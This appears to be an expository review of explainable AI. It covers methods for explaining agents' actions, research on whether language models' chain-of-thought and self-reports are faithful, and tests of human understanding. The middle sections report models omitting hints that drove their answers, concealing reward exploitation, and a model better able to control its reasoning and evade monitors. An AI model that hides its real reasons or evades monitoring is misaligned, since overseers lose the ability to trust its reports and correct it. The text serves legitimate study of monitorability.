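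Engineers can also use the parts to find faults. In a simulated moon landing, two agents learned to land safely, but almost entirely because of extra rewards that designers add to speed up learning, such as points for getting closer to the landing pad. The penalty for crashing hardly affected their decisions, which engineers could not have seen from the total values alone.

The explanation is faithful to the comparison because the robot chooses its action by adding up these same parts, but it doesn't show where the parts come from. A porter may learn that crowding counted for −5 in corridor A, but not whether the network responded to people, trolleys or a shadow on the floor.

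*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method to a broad class of actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate together. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several systems that combine it with other kinds of explanation. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) split expected outcomes by time instead, because a single value doesn't show when each one will occur. The delivery robot, for example, might report how many people it expects to meet in each of the next few minutes.

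### Following an action's effects to a goal

Another way to explain an action is to trace what it changes on the way to a goal. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) does this with a causal graph. An engineer draws the variables that matter and connects them with arrows, each labelled with the action that produces the effect. While the agent trains, a second program uses the agent's experience to estimate how strongly each action changes each variable.

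For the delivery robot, taking corridor B would affect how many people it meets, which affects how often it stops, and therefore when it arrives and whether Ward 6 can give its medicines on time. To answer a "why" question, the program follows this chain to the end but reports only the immediate effect, the goal and the variable just before the goal. The robot would say, "I took corridor B to meet fewer people, so that I would arrive early enough for the ward to give its medicines on time."

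A "why not" question requires a comparison. In Madumal and colleagues' example, an agent plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables. The agent builds a supply depot, and a viewer asks why it didn't build barracks. The program uses its equations to work out when barracks would have been the better choice, and finds that the agent would have needed three supply depots but has only one. It combines this difference with the agent's goal and answers that the agent is building up depots in order to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

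This answer may puzzle a viewer who doesn't know the game, because it leaves out the larger army that links depots to destruction. Army size was the same in both cases, so the rule of reporting only differences removed it.

The agent does not use the causal graph when it plays. The explanation comes from a separate model of how actions affect the game, so it may sound plausible without reflecting how the agent chose its action. Madumal and colleagues checked this indirectly by testing how well the causal model predicted the agent's next action in six environments. It was right about 95 per cent of the time in StarCraft, but only 57 per cent of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose movements vary continuously instead of coming from a short list. The model is therefore poor evidence of why the robot moves as it does.

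They then tested the StarCraft explanations with 120 people recruited online, in four equal groups. Participants watched five short clips, and those in three of the groups could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1 and a wrong prediction scored 0.

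People given causal explanations averaged 10.9 out of 16. This was significantly better than the averages for people given no explanations (8.5) and people told only which variables an action was likely to increase (9.0). People given causal explanations made about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight, compared with about 4.2 for those given no explanations. People given a more detailed version of the causal explanations averaged 10.2, which was not significantly better than no explanation. Trust in the agent didn't differ significantly between the groups.

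The main practical obstacle is that an engineer has to draw the graph by hand. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes a program that learns the graph's arrows from data, but someone still has to give it a list of the separate variables. A robot that receives only camera images has no such list.

### Correcting the person's model

Sometimes a person finds a robot's action strange because she lacks information that the robot has. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats an explanation as a correction to the person's model of the task.

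Let R be the robot's model, including its map, its goal and what each action requires and costs. Let H be what the nurse believes about the same things. For a plan p, cost(p, R) is what the plan costs according to the robot's model, and best(R) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The robot has chosen the cheapest plan it could find, so

cost(p, R) = best(R)

The nurse is puzzled if her model contains a cheaper plan:

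cost(p, H) > best(H)

An explanation is a set of corrections, all taken from R, that turns H into a new model H′ in which the robot's plan is as good as any other:

cost(p, H′) = best(H′)

Chakraborti and colleagues call the smallest such set a minimally complete explanation.

Suppose the robot takes corridor B and the nurse thinks it should have taken A. In her model, A takes 2 minutes, B takes 3.5 and a route through the basement takes 5. The robot knows three things she doesn't: corridor A is closed for cleaning, a new door has shortened the basement route to 3 minutes, and the basement lift is out of order. In the robot's model, B is the only route left.

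A program can find the smallest explanation by testing corrections on a copy of the nurse's model. If it corrects only the basement time or only the state of the lift, A is still the fastest route at 2 minutes. If it corrects only the state of corridor A, B becomes the fastest at 3.5 minutes. So the robot only needs to say "Corridor A is closed."

Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. Its tuck action does both. A person who doesn't know about these requirements sees no reason for the action. Telling her that the robot must tuck in its arm before moving is enough to explain it. Telling her only that the robot must lower its torso would make its plan seem to fail, because in her model tucking the arm doesn't lower the torso.

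A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose the robot later explains a trip to the hospital laundry by telling the nurse about the new basement door. She now thinks the basement route to Ward 6 takes 3 minutes, so the earlier choice of corridor B looks wrong again. If the robot had also told her about the broken lift when it explained that choice, the choice would still make sense to her. Chakraborti and colleagues use the term monotonicity for the property that an explanation still holds after the person learns more. It requires longer explanations, but is worth having when people work with the same robot for months.

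There may also be more than one minimal explanation. Suppose eight people are standing in the closed corridor, enough to make it slower than B even if it were open. If the nurse knows about neither the closure nor the crowd, learning about either would make B the best route in her model. Both explanations meet the formal condition, but only if she learns about the closure can she work out that B would still be the best route after the people left. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value some explanations more than others even when the theory treats them as equivalent.

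All of this assumes that the robot has the nurse's model in the same form as its own and that she can work out the best plan as well as it can. Neither assumption is realistic. Engineers would have to learn the nurse's model from her behaviour, and an error in it could lead the robot to explain something she already knew. The robot's map may also be wrong. If the cleaners have finished and the robot tells her "Corridor A is closed", it replaces her correct belief with a false one. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this by letting the person dispute a correction and update the robot's model instead.

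Some evidence suggests that people explain plans this way. In a later study, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked 22 people to play a robot in a collapsed building. Each had an accurate map and twelve planned routes, and had to justify the routes to a teammate by marking corrections on the teammate's faulty map. Most of the twelve people who were not told to be brief corrected every difference between the maps. Most of the ten who were told to use as little information as possible gave minimally complete explanations.

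Much of that shift is due to the instruction, but the results still show that people can find these minimal corrections. Participants were more confident that their corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments. The experiment tested how people produce explanations but did not test whether their teammates would have understood them.

The person may be wrong about the goal rather than the facts. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system by Tabrez and colleagues that looks for and corrects mistakes in a collaborator's understanding of what earns reward. For example, a nurse might assume that the robot should only minimize delivery time, when the hospital also wants it to avoid disturbing patients.

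A robot can sometimes avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the person expects, even if that is less efficient. That wouldn't work here, because corridor A is closed. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) proposes turning the person's question into a restriction on the plan. If the nurse asks "Why not corridor A?", the planner looks for the best plan that uses A and compares it with the original. Here it would find none. This method requires much less guessing about what the nurse believes, because she names the alternative herself.

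### Explaining a plan as it unfolds

A robot's plan may depend on many facts that its collaborator doesn't know. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that divides the explanation into parts and delivers each one when it becomes relevant. The robot might mention the closed corridor as it leaves the pharmacy and a broken lift only when it reaches the lifts.

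In the strictest version, the program compares the robot's plan with the plan the person expects and finds the first step where they differ. Just before that step, it gives her the corrections she needs to understand the step. It then works out what she now expects and looks for the next difference.

A later correction may change her view of an earlier step, as the news about the basement door did, so the program has to choose early corrections that will hold whatever it tells her later. Searching for them is slow, so Zakershahrak and colleagues use a faster approximate method that goes back and revises earlier parts when a conflict appears. The program therefore has to prepare the whole explanation before the robot sets off, even though she receives it in pieces.

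In a looser version, the robot explains only the next action, on the assumption that a busy person won't reconsider earlier ones. In another, the person may have several equally good plans in mind, and the robot's actions have to match only one of them. In tests with a simulated rover, participants found explanations spread over the plan less mentally demanding than explanations given all at once, and preferred them.

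### What people learned from a game-playing agent

If an agent explains enough single actions, people might work out how it decides in general. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested this in a laboratory study, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020). None of the 124 participants had studied computer science or taken an AI course.

The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it controlled a tank and chose which of up to four objects to attack. Before each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's choice and gave a reason. They then saw what it did and, depending on their group, an explanation. One group saw bars showing how much each of six types of reward contributed to each action's value. Another saw saliency maps, a form of feature attribution that highlights the parts of the input that most affected the agent's estimates.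 A third group saw both, and the fourth saw neither.

At the end, every participant described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored the descriptions against four facts: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, people who saw the bars did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The evidence that the maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

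The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent's values, which included large penalties for damaging its own side, even for attacks on enemies. The agent had learned these values while making occasional random moves, some of which hit friendly objects, and it kept them after the random moves stopped. Only eight participants noticed the flaw, and all eight had seen the bars. The bars accurately showed the values the agent used, but those values reflected a risk that no longer existed.

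This understanding took effort. Among the three groups with explanations, participants who saw the bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only the maps (p = 0.007). With four possible targets, the screen showed 24 bars, and the group with both explanations also had several rows of maps to study. That group felt more time pressure than expected from adding the separate effects of the bars and the maps.

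Better descriptions also didn't reliably lead to better predictions. Each group was the most accurate at some decisions, and Anderson and colleagues found no sign that any group improved over the 14 decisions. At three of them, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and people with none made the best. At one of these, someone without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Someone with both tried to weigh the tank's own health, which objects were enemies and how healthy each one was, and chose the wrong target.

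The bars seemed most useful when the agent behaved counterintuitively. It ignored enemy tanks that were threatening a friendly city, because its rewards came from forts and cities, not tanks. In all three situations with enemy tanks, the two groups that saw the bars predicted the agent's choice more accurately than the two that didn't. But the researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so another experiment would have to confirm it.

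Some participants tried to predict the agent's action by imagining what the next explanation would look like. People who saw the bars did this much more often than those who saw only the maps. The group that saw only the bars also referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group. They may have watched the game less closely because they were learning to predict the bars.

Madumal and colleagues did find better predictions, but their participants chose from a short list of possible actions, while Anderson and colleagues let people choose any object on the map. The games and explanations also differed, so the results don't establish that causal chains work better than value bars. Researchers need to test prediction separately, because the results show that a person can describe an agent's aims well and still misjudge its next move.

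### Where reasons for one action stop helping

A contrastive explanation leaves out everything that is the same for both options, including factors that may decide the next choice. Neither corridor had a resting ward in the morning, so the robot didn't mention one when it explained why it took corridor B, and the porter had no warning of its choice in the afternoon.

The explanation may not show the porter how to change the robot's behaviour either. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that explanations based on reward need further steps before people can act on them. The porter could know that crowding outweighed time by 2 points and still not know whether to retrain the robot, change its rewards or ask people to keep corridor A clear.

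Each method also depends on something a designer must supply. Reward decomposition needs meaningful reward types, defined before the agent starts learning. A robot trained on a single score for "good delivery" can't report separate scores for time and crowding. Causal chains need a list of variables and usually a graph. Model reconciliation needs an estimate of what the person believes and a planner that can find the best plan under different assumptions.

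An agent built on a language model may have none of these. It can choose its next tool call by generating text, without calculating separate values for the alternatives or keeping a model of the task that a planner can search. It can still answer "Why did you do that?" fluently, but the answer may not be faithful.

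## Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

Suppose a language model now plans the delivery robot's routes. It reads a description of the corridors, writes some reasoning and picks corridor B. When a porter asks why, it answers that corridor A was crowded. The model has learned from human text what a good explanation looks like, so it could give the same answer even if the crowding had not affected its choice.

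The model's reasons can come from three sources. One is its chain of thought. The model reads a question x, writes reasoning c, and then produces an answer y from both:

x → c, then (x, c) → y

The reasoning a model writes before answering can affect the answer, but the answer can also depend on something in the question that the reasoning leaves out. An explanation written afterwards cannot affect the choice, and the model may base it only on rereading the conversation. A report on internal states would describe the model's activations, which are the numbers its network computes while processing text.

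Researchers often assume that a model's chain of thought shows its real reasoning. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

### Testing the chain of thought with a hint

The usual test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers added biasing features to their prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' stated reasoning didn't mention them. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay critical of how people use such results, explains that if the answers change with the biasing feature while the reasoning stays roughly the same, they must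 depend on something besides the reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a typical version of the test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Pick one of the other options at random, say A. Ask the question again, but begin with "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A."
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to A.
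4. Check whether the reasoning for the new answer mentions the professor's opinion. A second language model usually does this.

The result is a rate:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

If the model switches on 40 questions and its reasoning mentions the professor on 10 of them, the rate is 25 per cent.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) gives this rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) summarizes these results and notes that reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off. When such training made the models exploit hints more often to earn reward, they mentioned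 this less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Across all models, it was 53.9 per cent for a user's suggested answer and 35.5 per cent for hints that appealed to consistency.

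These percentages are less precise than they look. In another analysis, Young applied three automatic methods of judging acknowledgement to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the suggested answers, some of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. Comparing rates across studies is therefore risky, although differences in judging alone can't account for the 50-point spread between Young's models.

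The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model may give the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers, and support each with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length still did this, but less often.

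### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test treats an incomplete account as a false one. A network carries out a vast number of small steps at once, and any readable summary has to leave most of them out. Even if the planning model writes "corridor A has eight people, so B will be quicker" without mentioning the head porter's preference for B, the crowd may still have contributed to the choice.

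Zaman and Srivastava tested this on three small models. The hint test classed at least 80 per cent of the relevant reasoning as unfaithful. They then replaced that reasoning with three dots to see whether the model would still give the answer the hint suggested. In many settings the answer changed more than 20 per cent of the time, so the reasoning had affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

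They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. If each attempt has a probability p of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of k attempts does so is roughly

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a one in eight chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentions it is about 88 per cent. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one of the models came close to 90 per cent after 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50. Repeated sampling hardly helped when the hint was hidden in a block of data or marked with black squares, so incompleteness doesn't explain every omission.

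This argument supports using the chain of thought as research material more than as an explanation for a collaborator. The porter sees only one piece of reasoning and cannot tell that the other fifteen would have mentioned the head porter.

### Reasoning that a model cannot do without

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave a more optimistic reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It argued that a model can use a clue like "the answer is A" within a single pass through its network, without writing anything down. A harder clue has to be worked out, and if the model needs to write to do that, the steps will probably appear in its written reasoning.

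METR used mathematics problems with whole-number answers that the model had failed ten times out of ten. If the model gave the right number when it had a clue, it must have used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to an email that gave the answer as four more than the solution to a brainteaser. For each clue, METR estimated the probability the model gave to the correct reading of the clue without written reasoning. If this was 1 per cent or less, METR classed the clue as requiring a chain of thought.

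The models used such clues in 21,272 runs. METR found only three of these runs in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

METR's result depends on how faithfulness is defined. Its relaxed definition accepts reasoning that shows every major step, even if it misstates where the steps came from. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". A model passes if its reasoning multiplies 8 by 2 and then adds 7, even if it says the idea to multiply came from a dream. Under METR's strict definition, the model has to acknowledge the clue, and the models did not do this reliably, even on complex clues.

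For someone watching for misconduct, the relaxed standard may be enough. METR had another language model read the reasoning and judge whether it relied on a clue. This judge caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that did and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. It did almost as well on the simplest clues, because it could see when a model reached the right number without solving the problem. The standard is less suited to a collaborator who asks for the reason, since the dream is a false answer to her question. METR acknowledges that the unnatural prompt it used to make the models rely on the clues may have made them mention the clues more often.

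In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026), Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues challenged the idea that a model's reasoning must be readable if the model needs it to reach the answer. They asked models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families to make a difficult medical diagnosis and compared the answers with and without one fact about the patient. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1 per cent of the time without it.

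Their measure works as follows. Suppose that a model reaches the correct diagnosis in 50 of 100 runs when the record states the patient's sex, and in 40 when it doesn't. At least 10 of the 50 correct answers then owe something to that fact:

minimum share influenced = (rate with the fact − rate without it) ÷ rate with the fact = (0.50 − 0.40) ÷ 0.50 = 20 per cent

If the reasoning mentions the patient's sex as an influence in only one of the 50 correct answers, that count is far below the minimum. In the actual experiment, sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24 per cent. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

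Bürger and colleagues use a simpler case to explain how this is possible. A model may need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, and then take the patient's age into account in a single pass. It needs the reasoning to reach the diagnosis, but not to factor in age. They distinguish four levels. At level 0, the model may not need the reasoning at all. At level 1, it needs the reasoning to reach the answer. At level 2, it cannot process the factor separately from the reasoning, for instance because age slightly biases many of the steps. At level 3, processing the factor itself takes a run of consecutive steps. They found omissions at levels 0, 1 and 2, and expect the reasoning to become a reliable guide only at level 3, when the run is long enough.

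This largely reconciles their results with those of METR, whose hard clues took several steps to decipher and so probably belong at level 3. The planning model may also have to write out its calculations for three routes and a broken lift. But a slight preference for corridors near the pharmacy requires no calculation, so it could affect the result without appearing in the written reasoning.

The method shows how often a fact must have mattered across many runs, but it can't identify which ones. It also assumes that any fact with a measurable effect is important enough to mention. A doctor might dispute that for a minor detail, but probably not for one that decides a fifth of the correct diagnoses.

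### Newer models and less readable reasoning

Bürger and colleagues are hopeful about level 3 only if the reasoning stays legible, training does not push the model to alter it, and the model does not have strong control over what it writes there. On the last condition, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI concludes that monitorability, the degree to which a monitor can tell from the reasoning what the model is up to, has decreased, and that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

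Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so it mainly shows what the model can do under instruction. It doesn't establish that a porter's routine question would get a less honest answer from Astra than from Sol. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Even so, OpenAI says the results highlight the need for ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought.

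Changes in how developers build models could matter more. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, networks that run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before they write anything. The experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself, because they expected other companies to extend the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque to people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

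### Reasons that a model gives afterwards

Most people who work with a language model see its final answer and perhaps a short justification, not the chain of thought. In Young's tests, a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but it may simply be missing because answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

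Asking the model a follow-up question may not help, as Jack Lindsey of Anthropic shows in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025). His experiment used a technique called concept injection. To find a pattern that represents bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Adding this pattern to the activations in an unrelated conversation makes the model process that conversation with the concept of bread active.

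Lindsey asked Claude models to name the word that came to mind when they read a sentence, but replaced the model's response with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model replied that it was an accident. When he injected the activation pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before the response, the model more often said it had meant the word, and in the examples he shows it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the pattern only after the response did not have a similar effect. The models were evidently using some trace of their earlier processing, not just rereading the conversation. The reasons they gave were still false, because the word had come from the experimenter.

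People also sometimes give reasons that aren't the real ones. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and almost all denied that position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explaining their own behaviour often report a plausible cause because they have no direct access to the real one. Psychologists call such sincere but invented accounts confabulation. With a language model, unlike a person, a researcher can rerun the same choice with one thing changed.

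### Detecting an injected thought

Lindsey's main experiment tested whether a model can report on its own activations. He told the model that he might inject a thought, using activation patterns for 50 random words, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A report counted as a success only if the model detected the injection before writing the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own text.

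Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the tests, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when the injection was at its most effective strength and location, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

Several controls support the result:

| Alternative explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model claims to detect thoughts whether or not there are any | Ask without injecting anything | No false claims in 100 trials for any of the released models |
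| Injection makes the model say yes to everything | Inject the same patterns before unrelated questions whose answer is no | No increase in yes answers |
| Any disturbance will do | Inject random numbers instead of a concept | Detection in 9 of 100 trials, and only at much higher strength |
| The model claims a detection so that it can mention the word | Let the model name any concept it likes if it detects nothing | Detection in 18 per cent of 50 trials |

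The model also depended on being told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injected concept. He also warns that a model may detect a concept correctly but invent other details in its report. One model that correctly detected a pattern for capital letters described it as "overly intense", but the experiment could not confirm that description.

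Later work confirms that models can detect something unusual but casts doubt on their descriptions of it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) again found no false positives, and concluded that the ability comes mostly from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on large open models. These could often detect that something was wrong but not identify it, and guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". An operator might therefore treat such a report as a warning that something unusual has happened, and the model's description of it as a guess.

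### Which internal states a model can report

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way in July 2026 to identify which of its activations a model can report. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activations makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to find patterns that the model could talk about in general, not just in one context. They call the space of these patterns the J-space.

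Only about 25 of the J-space's patterns are active at a time, and they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, but they largely determine what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and found "soccer" in the J-space just before it gave that answer. When they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

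This is partly true by construction, because the researchers had picked out the patterns by their effect on the model's words. They therefore took the model's full representation of each concept, obtained as Lindsey's was, and split it into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. Swapping it for another concept's inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the much larger outside part was swapped.

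The J-space also holds unspoken steps of reasoning. Before Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears there, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. In such a case, it seems the model could in principle report its reasoning accurately, even though it has written none of it down.

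Other processing bypasses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage with lines of roughly equal width and had it continue. It broke its new lines in the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When they asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. When they replaced every number in the forties with one in the sixties, the model answered 65, but the same replacement did not change where it broke its lines when it continued the passage.

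The report and the behaviour thus used the same information by different routes, and the experimenters could make the report false without changing the behaviour. They got a similar result with a passage in Spanish. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model identified the passage as French but kept writing fluent Spanish.

A model's answer to "why?" may therefore depend on what enters the J-space when someone asks, while the action may have depended on something else. If the planning model has a well-practised habit of avoiding dark patches on the floor, that habit may never pass through the J-space, where the model could report it. When the porter asks why, whatever seems relevant, such as the crowd, would enter the J-space instead. The model might then be unable to give an accurate account, however much it is trained to be honest.

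The method may also miss some concepts, because it detects only those that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues think it gives an incomplete picture of what the model can report. Their experiments cover Anthropic's own models, and the line-length test used only eleven passages and the language test only eight.

### Training models to explain themselves

A model's self-reports can improve with training. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, to report injected concepts, and the model then identified concepts that had not come up in training, such as "volcano". This is evidence of a skill in one artificial task, which the model could learn without getting better at explaining an ordinary decision.

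Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained a model to answer more useful questions in words, after first establishing the right answers by experiment. One kind of question asks what sort of text activates a particular pattern inside the network. A second asks what would happen to the answer if the experimenter replaced some activations with those from another text. A third asks whether the answer would change without a certain part of the prompt, such as "Hint: B". This third kind turns the hint test into a question for the model, and the researcher can easily check the reply by deleting the hint and running the model again.

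For the first kind of question, the researchers trained several models on tens of thousands of descriptions that other software had written of patterns from Llama-3.1-8B. A language model then scored the trained models' descriptions of new patterns by how well they matched the existing ones. The researchers also tested the trained models on complete sets of activations, which the training had not covered, and measured how well the descriptions predicted which texts would produce similar activations.

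| Method of describing Llama-3.1-8B | New patterns (match out of 100) | Complete activations (prediction score) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative, trained | 77 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, larger, trained after aligning its activations | 74 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family, trained | 70 | 21 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known pattern | 59 | 39 |
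| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40 | 43 |

Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations better than another model can, even a more capable one. But the closely related model did just as well, so the advantage may come from having activations in nearly the same format rather than from any special access to itself. The larger model also improved considerably once the researchers aligned its activations with the smaller one's. Training improved the description of complete activations only from 43 to 50.

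The checks are only as reliable as the answers that the researchers train on. The researchers scored the existing descriptions on how well they predicted a pattern's activity, and the descriptions got 43 out of 100, slightly below the trained model's 45. A model that reproduced these descriptions perfectly would reproduce their mistakes too. The trained model is a modified copy that describes the original, so its explanations may not hold for its own altered network.

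Translating activations into text would become more important if models stopped writing out their reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) studied models that reason in activations rather than words. The researchers translated these activations into text and trained monitors to use that text to detect whether the model had relied on a hint. On mathematics problems, the monitors caught up with a classifier that read the activations directly, and they largely kept this ability on unfamiliar material. On general questions, they did not catch up. A mathematical solution that relies on a hint often contains a step that doesn't follow from the one before, while an answer to a general question may contain no such gap.

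## How people come to understand a system in depth

An AI system's account of itself can be incomplete or wrong, so a porter who has heard the robot explain its decisions still has to check whether she understands them. The most direct way is to compare what she expects the robot to do with what it does.

### Four tests of understanding

Suppose the robot again uses its written formula, which adds 1 penalty point per minute, half a point per person and 3 points for a resting ward. Corridor A takes 2 minutes and has eight people to pass, while corridor B takes 3.5 minutes and has one.

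| Test | Question for the porter | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a new case | A ward on corridor B is resting. Which corridor will the robot take? | A, at 6 points against 7 |
| Predict the effect of a change | What if each person counted 0.7 points? | B, at 7.2 points against 7.6 |
| Spot an error | The rest hour is over, but the robot still takes A. Is that right? | No, B now costs only 4 points |
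| Correct it | What should she change? | Probably the robot's timetable of rest hours, not its weights |

A good test of understanding includes trips on which a simple guess and the robot's real policy give different answers. Otherwise, if the robot takes corridor B on 90 trips out of 100, a porter who always predicts B will be right 90 per cent of the time without understanding how the robot chooses its route.

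People can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices using a simple statistical model. Those who could see a two-factor model's formula predicted its output better. But seeing a model's formula made people worse at noticing when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, perhaps because the extra numbers distracted them.

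Programmers face the last test whenever they maintain software that someone else wrote. For his doctoral research in the 1980s, Letovsky analysed what programmers said aloud while they did this work (*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, 2026). This is a more demanding way to study understanding than asking people whether a program makes sense to them.

### Why a feeling of understanding is unreliable

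People often overestimate how well they understand things. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, because trying to explain the devices had exposed gaps they hadn't noticed.

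Rozenblit and Keil call this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for procedures, such as how to bake biscuits. They suggest the illusion arises partly because people mistake what they could work out with the device in front of them for what they already know.

Explanations of AI systems can also make people overestimate how well they understand the system. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik and colleagues showed people without technical training how much each factor had contributed to a single prediction. They ran one study with 40 participants and an online study with 107. Participants became less confident that they understood the system once the researchers tested their understanding. A questionnaire with only the question "Do you understand the robot better now?" would not have revealed this overestimate.

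### Showing the whole policy

If the policy is simple enough, an engineer can just show it to the porter. One way is a decision tree, a chart of questions that leads to an action. In the robot's formula, the extra minute and a half in corridor B is worth three people, and a resting ward is worth another six. The whole policy therefore fits into three questions:

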